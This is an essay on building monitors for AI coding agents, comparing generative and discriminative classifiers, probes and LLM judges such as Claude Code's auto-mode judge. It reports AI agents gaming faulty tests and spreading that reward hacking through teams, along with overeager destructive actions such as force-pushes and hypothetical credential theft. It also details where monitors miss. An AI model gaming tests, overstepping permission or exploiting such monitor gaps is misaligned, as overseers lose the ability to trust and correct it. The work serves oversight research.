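A generative model of transcripts x and labels y is trained to maximise log P(x, y), which is the sum of log P(x) and log P(y|x). A classifier trained with cross-entropy maximises only log P(y|x), so its loss doesn't depend on whether it can predict the contents of a log file. This training also doesn't teach it to recognise a run unlike any in its training data, and it may give such a run a confident score.

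The loss also does not reflect how much harm each mistake would do in use. If the classifier is equally confident both times, missing a theft adds no more to the loss than missing a wasted step. Builders can weight the examples during training, or they can account for how harmful each mistake is later, when they choose the threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did the latter with classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging harmless questions about cybersecurity.

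### A model trained on damaged runs

Liu and colleagues built their monitor, TrajAD, by fine-tuning a language model to find faults in agent runs. They needed training examples of faulty runs with the first bad step marked. Collections of agent runs contain few of those, so Liu and colleagues made their own by damaging good runs.

The researchers started with 37,625 expert runs from a public collection covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. A language model checked the logic of each run, and 34,436 passed. The researchers then altered one step in a run, preferably in the middle, and a language model wrote the rest so that it followed from the altered step. Because they knew which step they had changed, they could label the run and locate the error without separate annotation. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which they paired with the originals.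 People who reviewed 500 examples agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

The faults fall into three classes of about equal size. In "task failure", the agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool, and the task fails. In "process inefficiency", it finishes the task but loops or takes a detour. In "unwarranted continuation", it keeps working after the task is done or has become impossible. The researchers created cases of unwarranted continuation by, for example, removing a tool the agent needed, or inserting a message that the task was complete and having the agent ignore it.

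TrajAD takes the instruction and the trajectory as input and writes a short report with a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where y_t is the t-th token of the report. This is cross-entropy applied to each token of the report in turn. Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, and trained small add-on matrices amounting to 1.8% of its parameters on a single graphics processor.

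TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5% on runs held back from training. Half of the test runs were faulty, so it misjudged about one run in six. The same model without that training had a precision of 79.1% and a recall of 69.0%.

Training helped more with finding the faulty step. In early experiments, models could name the right step about 71.5% of the time without identifying what was wrong with it. An answer therefore counted as correct only if the step number matched and the description of the error roughly resembled the true one. By that measure, TrajAD was right 53.8% of the time, and no untrained model exceeded 9.1%. The comparison included only small open models of at most eight billion weights, so it does not show how TrajAD would compare with a leading model used as a judge.

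More data and a larger model did not always improve TrajAD's results. Its F1, averaged over the good and faulty classes, peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 examples and fell to 81.8% with the full set. A fine-tuned model with eight billion weights reached only 79.0%.

A version of the classifier trained without simulated physical tasks detected faults in those tasks almost as well as one trained on all five fields, with an F1 of 83.1% against 83.8%. It found the faulty step less often, 38.3% of the time against 52.5%. This is evidence that the skill transfers to unfamiliar tasks, but the researchers had made the faults in the same way in every field. A language model also wrote the ending of every faulty run, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing, which would be shortcut learning.

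The three classes describe how well an agent works, not whether it has permission for what it does. An agent that uses someone else's token to repair the deployment efficiently has not failed, looped or gone on too long, so even a perfect version of TrajAD could classify the run as normal. To catch such agents, a company needs labels for whether each action was permitted. These are harder to produce by automatically damaging a run, because they depend on what the user allowed.

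### Probes on the agent's own model

A separate classifier like TrajAD has to process the transcript itself. A probe avoids this work by using the activations that the agent's model has already computed. In the simplest probe, a is the list of activations at one token, and the output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·a + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b, usually by minimising cross-entropy, and leaves the agent's model unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

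The label usually applies to a whole run, which causes trouble when the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose that half of the training runs that begin with an ordinary repair end in theft. Cross-entropy then pushes the probe towards 0.5 throughout the ordinary opening, although nothing bad has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probes detect attempts to get help with weapons from a chatbot, solved the problem by giving each token's loss the weight

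w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where z_t is the probe's log-odds at token t, averaged over a window of 16 tokens. Take a bad run with log-odds of −3, −3 and 3 at three points. The unweighted average loss is 2.05, nearly all of it from the two points before the harm begins. With the weights it is 0.06, so the probe can give low scores until something bad happens. If the run is good, the same log-odds give a loss of 3.03 instead of 1.05, which makes a single confident false alarm expensive.

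The probe's builders must also decide how to combine thousands of token scores into one verdict. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several methods on prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes in this table only on short prompts, and the ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
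|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt can hide a short attack, as it hid the odd steps in Advani's trajectories. Taking the highest score finds the attack but raises more false alarms on long harmless prompts, which have many more chances to produce a high score. The attention probe limits both errors by learning which tokens matter and averaging within windows of ten tokens. It came close to the judge in this table at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, compared with the judge's 14%. An agent's run also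 unfolds gradually, so this weakness may matter more for agents than the good results on single prompts. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 attempts to extract information about weapons. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. They then ran a probe on all Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without acting on its verdicts. It passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a fine-tuned language model, and the combined system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. That figure includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a language-model classifier on every exchange.

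There are fewer published figures of this kind for agents. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking, or earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies this cheating and can be read in real time.

A probe does not have to be discriminative. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, made one by subtracting the average activations of rule-breaking texts from those of compliant texts, and scoring new texts along the resulting direction. If the activations in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution with average μ and the same variance s² in every direction, then

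log( P(a|bad) / P(a|good) ) = (μ_bad − μ_good)·a / s² + constant

so their score gives the same ranking as the likelihood ratio, with the sign reversed. This is a simple form of discriminant analysis, the generative method in Efron's 1975 comparison. The formula has the same shape as the linear probe's, and only the way of choosing the weights differs. On written cases about regulations such as data protection, the method reached an AUROC of 0.952, and a probe trained on the same activations reached 0.966. But a direction that Sadhu and colleagues fitted to the sentiment of film reviews scored 0.914, so much of the task could be solved by tone.

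### Claude Code's judge

An LLM judge can start work without labelled runs, because its builders can write down what they want it to block. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, as the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. OpenAI's judge for its internal coding agents assigned each interaction a category and a severity within 30 minutes of its end, according to IT Brief UK, and covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. Judges use more compute than probes, because a language model has to process each transcript. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by its Astra model outside the company. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, describes the compute this takes as significant.

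Claude Code's monitor, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, evaluates actions before they happen. At launch it used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review them through version control. It does check shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the delegation of work to other agents, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an outside test of 128 ambiguous cases found a miss rate of 81%, partly because many risky changes were made as file edits, which the monitor didn't check.

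Following its prompt, the judge checks the action against the rules on what to block, then a short list of exceptions, and then what the user authorised. The default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review. One exception allows the agent to install software packages that the project already lists. The judge must consider what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge evaluates the script. It must also read permission narrowly. A request to clean up branches, which are parallel versions of the code, does not authorise deleting them in bulk, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

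The judge has two stages. In the first, a fast filter, the model answers yes or no with a single token. If it answers yes, it gets the same input again, except that the final instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding. Since almost all of the input is unchanged, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage. Anthropic tested the design on ordinary calls by its employees, real overeager actions and synthetic attempts to leak data.

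| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can release an action that the fast stage blocked, but it can't block one that the fast stage allowed. Adding it can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses. The figures imply that the reasoning stage released 95% of the ordinary calls that reached it, 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks. The leaks were probably easier to judge because the command often contained the evidence, such as a password being sent to an outside address. Judging an overeager action depends more on what the user asked for.

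The judge receives the user's messages because they are the main evidence of permission and the agent did not write them. It also receives the agent's tool calls, because they determine what will happen. It does not receive the agent's prose, which could falsely claim that the user had implicitly approved an action or that a file certainly belonged to the agent.

Removing the rest loses some useful evidence. If the user never named the job the agent is about to cancel, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. The judge will also miss an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a bad aim, though a separate monitor of the reasoning might catch it. It can still flag an agent that hides a bad aim in its reasoning if the agent's action breaks a rule.

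### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. These actions included deletions, changes to shared infrastructure and force-pushes, which overwrite a project's recorded history. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as permission to force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated that approval as covering the new one.

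Anthropic's engineers tried to correct this by rewriting the prompt, but every fix they found did more harm than good. The problem is hard because the same force-push can be acceptable after one request but not after another. A judge that required explicit permission for every detail would block many actions that users wanted.

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the judge might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when the judge had too little information about the environment. Extra facts can help with the second problem. By August 2026, after outside testers had attacked the system, Anthropic was giving the judge the state of the project's version control before commands that could discard unsaved work. The system also checked whether code was about to go to a public or private destination. These facts come from the software environment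 rather than from the agent's own account, which could distort them.

Anthropic now designs the judge never to approve leaks of code or passwords, even if the user asks for them. A user who wants to send such data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The same announcement compared the monitor with human approval, which also has trouble with dangerous commands.

### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

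A judge's verdict may not depend on the rule it is given. On many benchmarks, a judge can get the right answer just from whether the case sounds like a violation, regardless of what the rule says. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rules from their written cases, their probe's average AUROC rose by 0.003.

One test is designed so that neither the rule nor the case is enough on its own to determine the answer. Each set combines two opposite rules with two cases. Suppose one rule requires a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other requires it to keep them for at least 90 days. A company that deletes its records after 30 days complies with the first rule and breaks the second, while a company that deletes them after 400 days does the reverse. A detector that ignores the rule will get at least two of the four combinations wrong or tied, and random guessing gets all four right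 only 6.25% of the time.

On 200 such sets, an 8-billion-parameter judge that had to answer in a single token scored an AUROC of 0.507 and got no set entirely right. When the same judge could reason step by step, its AUROC rose to 0.849 and it got 74% of the sets right. The reasoning version was tested on only 40 of the sets with one prompt, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to sampling error.

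The same is true of consent, because a classifier has to consider the force-push and the user's message together. Claude Code's fast stage also answers in a single token, which may be part of why it needs a reasoning stage to clear so many false alarms. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far more capable than the judge in that test, and may relate the message to the action without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's error rates don't show whether the single-token answer contributes to the false alarms, because the fast stage was also instructed to lean towards blocking.

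### Is a judge that considers innocent explanations still discriminative?

Faced with the credentials file, a reasoning judge may write that the login token could have expired, that an honest agent would then need the file, and that theft is therefore unlikely. This looks much like the generative monitor that explained the action away. But whether a monitor is generative depends on what it estimates, and the judge still turns a transcript into a verdict. If r is the text of its reasoning, then

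P(bad|x) = Σ_r P(r|x) × P(bad|x, r)

where the sum covers every reasoning text that the judge might write. Each term starts from the transcript x and leads towards the verdict. None of them gives P(x|bad) or P(x|good). In its output, the judge is discriminative.

The model might still reach its output through something like a generative calculation, such as internally comparing how often honest and dishonest agents open such files. Its written reasoning is weak evidence of this, because the verdict may not depend on that reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues found an example in Latent Policy Guard, a classifier that receives a list of rules and cites the one that applies. It cited the right position in the list 91% to 95% of the time. But when they replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

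The improvement from 0.507 to 0.849 shows that reasoning can affect a verdict. But a judge can reason correctly about a 90-day limit without estimating any probabilities, so the improvement does not show that the judge had a model of how good and bad cases arise.

The inverse planner that combined a language model with Bayes' rule is generative even though the language model supplied the probabilities, because its conclusion had to follow from them. A judge that writes down the same estimates can still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

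Developers can test whether a judge's probabilities at least fit together. In the invented figures for the credentials file, 94.6% of the agents that open it have an expired token. The probability of misuse is 0.15% for those agents and about 33% for the rest, so before anyone checks the token it must be

0.946 × 0.15% + 0.054 × 33% ≈ 1.9%

If a judge accepted those shares but answered 10% before the check, its answers would be inconsistent, and no single probability model could produce them all. Consistent answers would not prove that the judge had a generative model, because a perfect discriminative classifier would give them too.

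If misuse becomes ten times as common, the operator of a generative monitor can raise the prior to match, which makes the odds of misuse ten times higher for every transcript. The operator of an LLM judge can add the same fact to the prompt, but has to rerun the judge on labelled cases to find out how its verdicts have changed.

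## Which approach copes better with few bad examples and changed conditions?

A monitor's builders may have only a few bad runs to learn from, and agents may start to work in ways that the builders' data do not contain. Changing the prior helps with neither problem. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared generative and discriminative classifiers on such problems using tables of measurements, short texts and photographs. These comparisons did not involve monitors for AI agents, but recent experiments show how quickly agents' behaviour can change.

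### How many examples does each kind need?

In Efron's 1975 comparison, the features in each class followed a bell-shaped distribution, exactly as discriminant analysis, the generative method, assumes. On such data, logistic regression would typically need 1.5 to 2 times as many examples as discriminant analysis to come equally close to the lowest possible error.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found that the gap could be much larger for a simpler generative method called naive Bayes. Suppose a monitor describes each run by n yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent opened a credentials file. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent of one another within good runs and within bad runs. It counts how often each feature value x_i occurs in each class, then adds up the evidence:

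score = log( P(bad) / P(good) ) + Σ log( P(x_i|bad) / P(x_i|good) )

A positive score means the run is more likely bad than good. Logistic regression also adds up a weight for each feature, but it fits all the weights together so that the total matches the labels as closely as possible.

With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it can produce any rule that naive Bayes can. The proof is for a version of logistic regression that directly minimises the number of wrong verdicts. Naive Bayes can be less accurate because it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose that opening the credentials file always triggers a second feature, "read a file outside the project", and that each has a likelihood ratio of 10. Naive Bayes multiplies the two ratios to get 100, while logistic regression can split the weight between the features.

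With limited data, naive Bayes can be ahead. Under certain conditions it comes close to its final error after a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of n, whereas logistic regression needs a number that grows in proportion to n. The reason is that naive Bayes estimates only simple proportions. With m examples of a class, the chance that one estimated proportion is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). There are 2n proportions, so to keep the chance of any such error below δ, it is enough to have

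m = log(4n/δ) / (2ε²)

examples of each class. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, this comes to about 450 examples for 100 features and 680 for 10,000 features.

A monitor needs this many examples of each class, which is difficult when bad runs are rare. If 1% of runs are bad, collecting 450 bad ones takes about 45,000 runs. Ng and Jordan avoid this problem by assuming that each class makes up at least some fixed share of the examples. Their result also requires most scores to be well away from zero, so that small errors in the proportions seldom change a verdict. This happens if, for example, a fixed fraction of the features differ between the classes and the features are not too strongly correlated. An agent's transcript may not meet that condition, since most of it is unrelated to whether the agent is behaving well.

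Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 public datasets. Naive Bayes was usually more accurate with few training examples. Logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as examples were added, except on a few datasets, most of them very small. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments and doubted that the pattern was reliable. They found it in all eight datasets of continuous measurements but in only three of the seven datasets of categories. When they let the generative model include correlations between features, the pattern appeared in six of the eight continuous datasets.

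Xue and Titterington also generated 16 artificial datasets. The generative model did best at every sample size when the data matched its assumptions. When the data badly violated those assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, and the generative model had no convincing lead at small sample sizes. They concluded that the choice depends on whether the builder is more confident in a model of how the data arise or in a model of the label given the data.

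The artificial data had only two features, too few for n and log n to differ much. In the real continuous datasets, most features failed a statistical test for the bell shape that the generative model assumed, but that model still did better when examples were few. A simple model can therefore be the better choice with little data even when its assumptions are wrong, because it has less to estimate.

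### Few labels, many labels and model size

Kasa and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They tested five kinds of classifier, each at three sizes, on nine text datasets, using seven amounts of training data from 128 examples up to the full set. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 training runs. They trained every model from scratch, so none began with any knowledge of language.

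Three of the five kinds are the discriminative encoder and two generative classifiers, one that puts the label before the text and one that puts it after. The fourth is a masked model, which learns by predicting the 15% of tokens hidden from it. The fifth is a diffusion model, which learns to restore a text as more of it is removed. To classify a text, the masked and diffusion models fill in a missing word after the phrase "The label is".

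| Model size | Few labelled examples | All labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All close to random guessing | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Label-first and diffusion models ahead of the encoder | Masked model best |

The old pattern therefore depends on model size. With one layer, only the encoder improved as the data grew, which matters for a monitor that must be small and fast. With 12 layers, the generative models did best when there were few labels, and the encoder was not the best even with all the labels. Kasa and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden words works like a round of pretraining, which steers the masked model towards solutions that generalise better.

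When there were few labels, putting the label last usually gave worse results that varied more between repetitions, but with the full data it usually gave better results.

A generative classifier may classify accurately but still give poor probabilities. On film-review sentences graded on a five-level scale, the encoder was well calibrated at every sample size, whereas the masked model was well calibrated only with plenty of data. With few labels, the 12-layer label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last version on seven of the nine datasets. The diffusion model, as Kasa and colleagues used it, output only a label, with no usable probability. Making the models larger left calibration unchanged or made it worse.

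A generative classifier can become overconfident when small errors add up. If it misjudges the log-likelihood ratio by 0.02 nats per token, always in the same direction, the error over a 300-token review is 6 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 400. The average text length in these datasets ranged from 22 to 314 tokens, far shorter than a long agent run.

Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts by deleting random tokens or replacing them with other random tokens. The table shows how much damage the 12-layer models could take before their F1 fell by 10%, averaged over the datasets.

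| Model | Tokens deleted | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Label-first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Label-last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Masked | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The diffusion model did best, probably because it is trained to repair damaged text. The label-first model, which is the closest of the five to a generative monitor built on an ordinary language model, tolerated less damage than the encoder.

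### Shortcuts

Suppose most of the thefts in a training set happened on one old server. A classifier can label those runs correctly by recognising the server's name, but then miss thefts on other servers. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the label means, is called a shortcut.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares the two approaches on five datasets that contain shortcuts or changes of setting. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. Camelyon contains tissue images from several hospitals, one of which is kept for testing, and FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years. CivilComments contains online comments, some toxic, that mention various groups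 of people.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Depending on the dataset, "shifted" means the group on which the classifier did worst, the new hospital, or, for FMoW, the worst region in later years. Li and colleagues tested a standard classifier and three discriminative methods designed to resist shortcuts, and the table shows the best shifted result among the four.

| | Ordinary, standard | Ordinary, generative | Shifted, standard | Shifted, best discriminative | Shifted, generative |
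|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best under every shift, although on CelebA a discriminative classifier trained on rebalanced data nearly matched it. CivilComments is the only text collection, so it is the closest to an agent's transcript. On CivilComments, the generative classifier scored 8 points higher than the standard one on the worst group but made more than twice as many errors on ordinary comments.

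Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. Once a discriminative classifier can label most training runs confidently from the server's name, its cross-entropy on those runs is close to zero, and it learns almost nothing more about theft from them. A generative classifier still has to predict the rest of each transcript, so it keeps learning from those runs. On CivilComments, the training signal from comments that fitted the shortcut soon vanished in the discriminative model but stayed roughly constant in the generative one.

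Another possibility was that predicting text helps simply because it gives a model better features. To test this, Li and colleagues trained one architecture in three ways. Predicting only the label gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, predicting both the text and the label gave 35.4%, and predicting the text from the label gave 61.4%. These results fit poorly with Kasa and colleagues' explanation of why their masked model did so well, although their model also used the words after each gap and faced no change of conditions.

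Most current monitors start from pretrained models, and there is little evidence on how the two approaches compare in that case. In a preliminary test on CelebA, Li and colleagues used a discriminative image model pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The pretraining helped, but the generative classifier, trained from scratch, kept most of its advantage under the shift.

### When the generative advantage disappears

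Li and colleagues also built an artificial case simple enough to analyse, in which the label y is +1 or −1. A core feature is centred on y with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it separates the classes almost perfectly. A shortcut feature equals a constant B times y in 90% of cases and −B times y in the rest. More than a thousand other features are pure noise.

Discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it heavily until trained on thousands. Their overall accuracy was about the same, but logistic regression did much worse on the minority of cases where the shortcut was misleading.

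The formula for discriminant analysis shows why. With ample data, discriminant analysis weights each of these features by the difference between the two class averages, divided by the variance within a class. For the core feature, this is 2 / 0.15², or about 89. If B is 1, the shortcut's averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4, and it hardly matters. If the core feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 5.6, and the shortcut counts nearly as much. In the version with this larger standard deviation, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

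The results also depended on the amount of noise, meaning how much the irrelevant features varied. When they varied little, the discriminative method tended to do better on both ordinary and shifted data. When they varied a lot, it overfitted to them and the generative method did better. In between, the discriminative method did better on ordinary data and the generative method did better under shift.

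An expired login token is like the clean core feature in the artificial case, because a server record shows whether the token has expired. It is harder to tell whether a user consented to an action, as with the force-pushes that Claude Code's monitor wrongly allowed. If the artificial case carries over, a generative monitor would have less of an advantage in judging consent.

### Why the two studies disagree about robustness

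Kasa and colleagues found their label-first model more fragile than the encoder, while Li and colleagues found the same kind of model more robust than a discriminative one. Kasa and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues tested shortcuts, which are real patterns in the training data that harm a classifier if it stops learning once it has found them. Kasa and colleagues tested random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, but a generative classifier still has to assign them a probability under each label.

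If each of 100 random tokens shifts the log-likelihood ratio up or down by 0.5 nats, these shifts partly cancel, but their total is still typically about 5 nats, enough to offset a likelihood ratio of nearly 150. An encoder that has learned to ignore most tokens is less affected by this noise.

An agent monitor would face both problems. Moving the agent to a new server breaks a shortcut based on the old server's name. A tool that starts printing corrupted output adds noise. Neither study predicts which problem would be more common in practice.

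### Where would the bad examples come from?

Pretraining can reduce the number of labelled runs an agent monitor needs. Claude Code's judge started with written rules and no labelled runs, and TrajAD's underlying model could detect many faulty runs before its training. A generative monitor can start from a pretrained language model too. The advantage that Kasa and colleagues measured at 128 labels may therefore shrink or reverse when both kinds of monitor start with broad knowledge of software and language.

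A generative monitor that estimates P(x|bad) also needs bad examples, although a baseline does not. If a kind of misbehaviour makes up 2% of bad runs, a random sample of 52 bad runs has a 35% chance of containing no examples of it, and Anthropic's test set has only 52 real overeager actions. To estimate the likelihood ratio, the builders can at least combine a detailed model of good runs, which are plentiful, with a crude model of bad ones.

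Researchers usually make up for a shortage of bad examples with synthetic ones. Liu and colleagues added faults to good runs to train TrajAD, and Advani inserted out-of-place steps to set Trajectory Guard's threshold. Such examples contain the faults their makers thought of, in proportions the makers chose. TrajAD's three classes of fault are about equal in size because Liu and colleagues built the data that way, and real faults may be distributed quite differently.

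The examples can also contain a shortcut. Suppose one language model writes all the synthetic thefts, and its style appears in 99% of them but in only 1% of good runs. A monitor trained on this data will treat the absence of that style as evidence of innocence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.99, and a real theft will usually lack the style. In the invented figures for the credentials file, opening the file with a working token has a likelihood ratio of 500. If the monitor treats the two clues as independent, it multiplies their ratios and gets about 5, which lowers the probability of misuse from 33% to 0.5%.

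A generative monitor would probably make the same mistake. In Li and colleagues' artificial case, the generative model avoided the shortcut because the core feature was more consistent. In this synthetic data, the language model's style is the most consistent feature, so a generative monitor would probably rely on that style. Builders can reduce the problem by having the same language model rewrite some good runs, so its style appears in both classes. They can also reserve every real bad run for testing. A baseline that learns only from real good runs is unaffected, unless its builders use synthetic runs to set the threshold.

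### When good agents start to behave differently

Suppose the company switches to a new version of its agent that runs a trial deployment before the real one in 40% of repairs, which the old version never did. A baseline fitted to the old version may give the new step a surprisal of 6.9 nats, the same as for opening the credentials file after an edit. A threshold low enough to catch the agent opening that file will now also flag 40% of honest repairs. Giving the agent a new tool would cause false alarms in the same way.

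A classifier may ignore the trial deployment because nothing in its training linked that step to a label. That is correct here, but it may also ignore a new tool that the agent uses to leak data. The operator is bound to notice the baseline's failure because it produces so many alarms, but may not notice the classifier's failure until someone finds the damage.

One advantage of a generative monitor is that its builders can update it without labelling any new thefts. They can refit P(x|good) on ordinary runs of the agent's new version and keep their model of bad runs. This works only if the new version misbehaves in the same ways as the old one.

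The refit has a danger of its own, because nobody has checked most live traffic. If a share c of the runs involve misuse, the baseline learns a mixture:

P(action) = (1 − c) × P(action|good) + c × P(action|bad)

Suppose an agent opens the credentials file with a working token, and the probability of this action is 0.001 in good runs and 0.5 in misuse. If the training data contains no misuse, the action has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. The surprisal falls to about 3.7 nats with 5% misuse in the data and 1.9 with 30%. Contamination would also weaken a monitor that uses likelihood ratios. At 30% misuse, the ratio for this action would fall from 500 to about 3.

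### Can misbehaviour become that common?

Agents that work in teams can pick up cheating from one another, which makes a share of 30% more plausible than it would be if they misbehaved independently and rarely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution always failed it. Their instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required them to report any task they could not complete.

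In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work. Work that passed the visible tests was marked as accepted. 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record.

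In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could read the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings kept the final share at 12%.

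Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, though it is unclear how strongly.

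Vaid did not test a baseline, so the effect on one is an inference. In a separate test, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty, which gives a cheat a surprisal of about 4.4 nats. If an operator refitted the baseline to each round of the networks' traffic, a cheat's surprisal would be 2.2 nats at a share of 11% and 1.2 nats at 30%, so the alarm would weaken as cheating spread.

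A classifier with fixed labels would not drift in this way. Vaid's own method of counting cheats resembles such a classifier. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models checked the flags against a written definition without knowing which experimental group the code came from. The program's precision was 0.78 in the first experiment and, after a revision, at least 0.994 in the next six. Its task was easier because it looked for a single, known kind of cheating.

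Retraining can still corrupt a classifier. If its builders used "accepted" in the shared record as the label for good work, they would teach it that cheats are good, because the cheats had passed the faulty test. The sample-size results also assume independent examples, and a monitor may learn little more from a hundred cheats copied from one teammate than from the first one.

Operators can limit the damage by refitting only on runs that someone has checked, using labels that don't come from the test the agents were trying to pass. They can also keep a frozen copy of the old baseline running alongside the new one. If cheating spreads, the frozen copy will raise more alarms and the refitted one will not. A harmless new version of the agent would produce the same pattern, so a person would have to read a sample of the flagged runs to find out which had happened.

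## What is an alarm worth when bad behaviour is rare?

When good actions vastly outnumber bad ones, almost all of a monitor's alarms may be false, even if the monitor rarely makes a mistake. This applies to both generative and discriminative monitors. The arithmetic comes from statistics and computer security, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from real coding agents that show its practical effect.

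### Forty thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor has the same recall (83%) and false-positive rate (0.4%) as Claude Code's two-stage classifier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Good actions | 40,000 | 9,959,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 40,083 | 9,959,917 | 10,000,000 |

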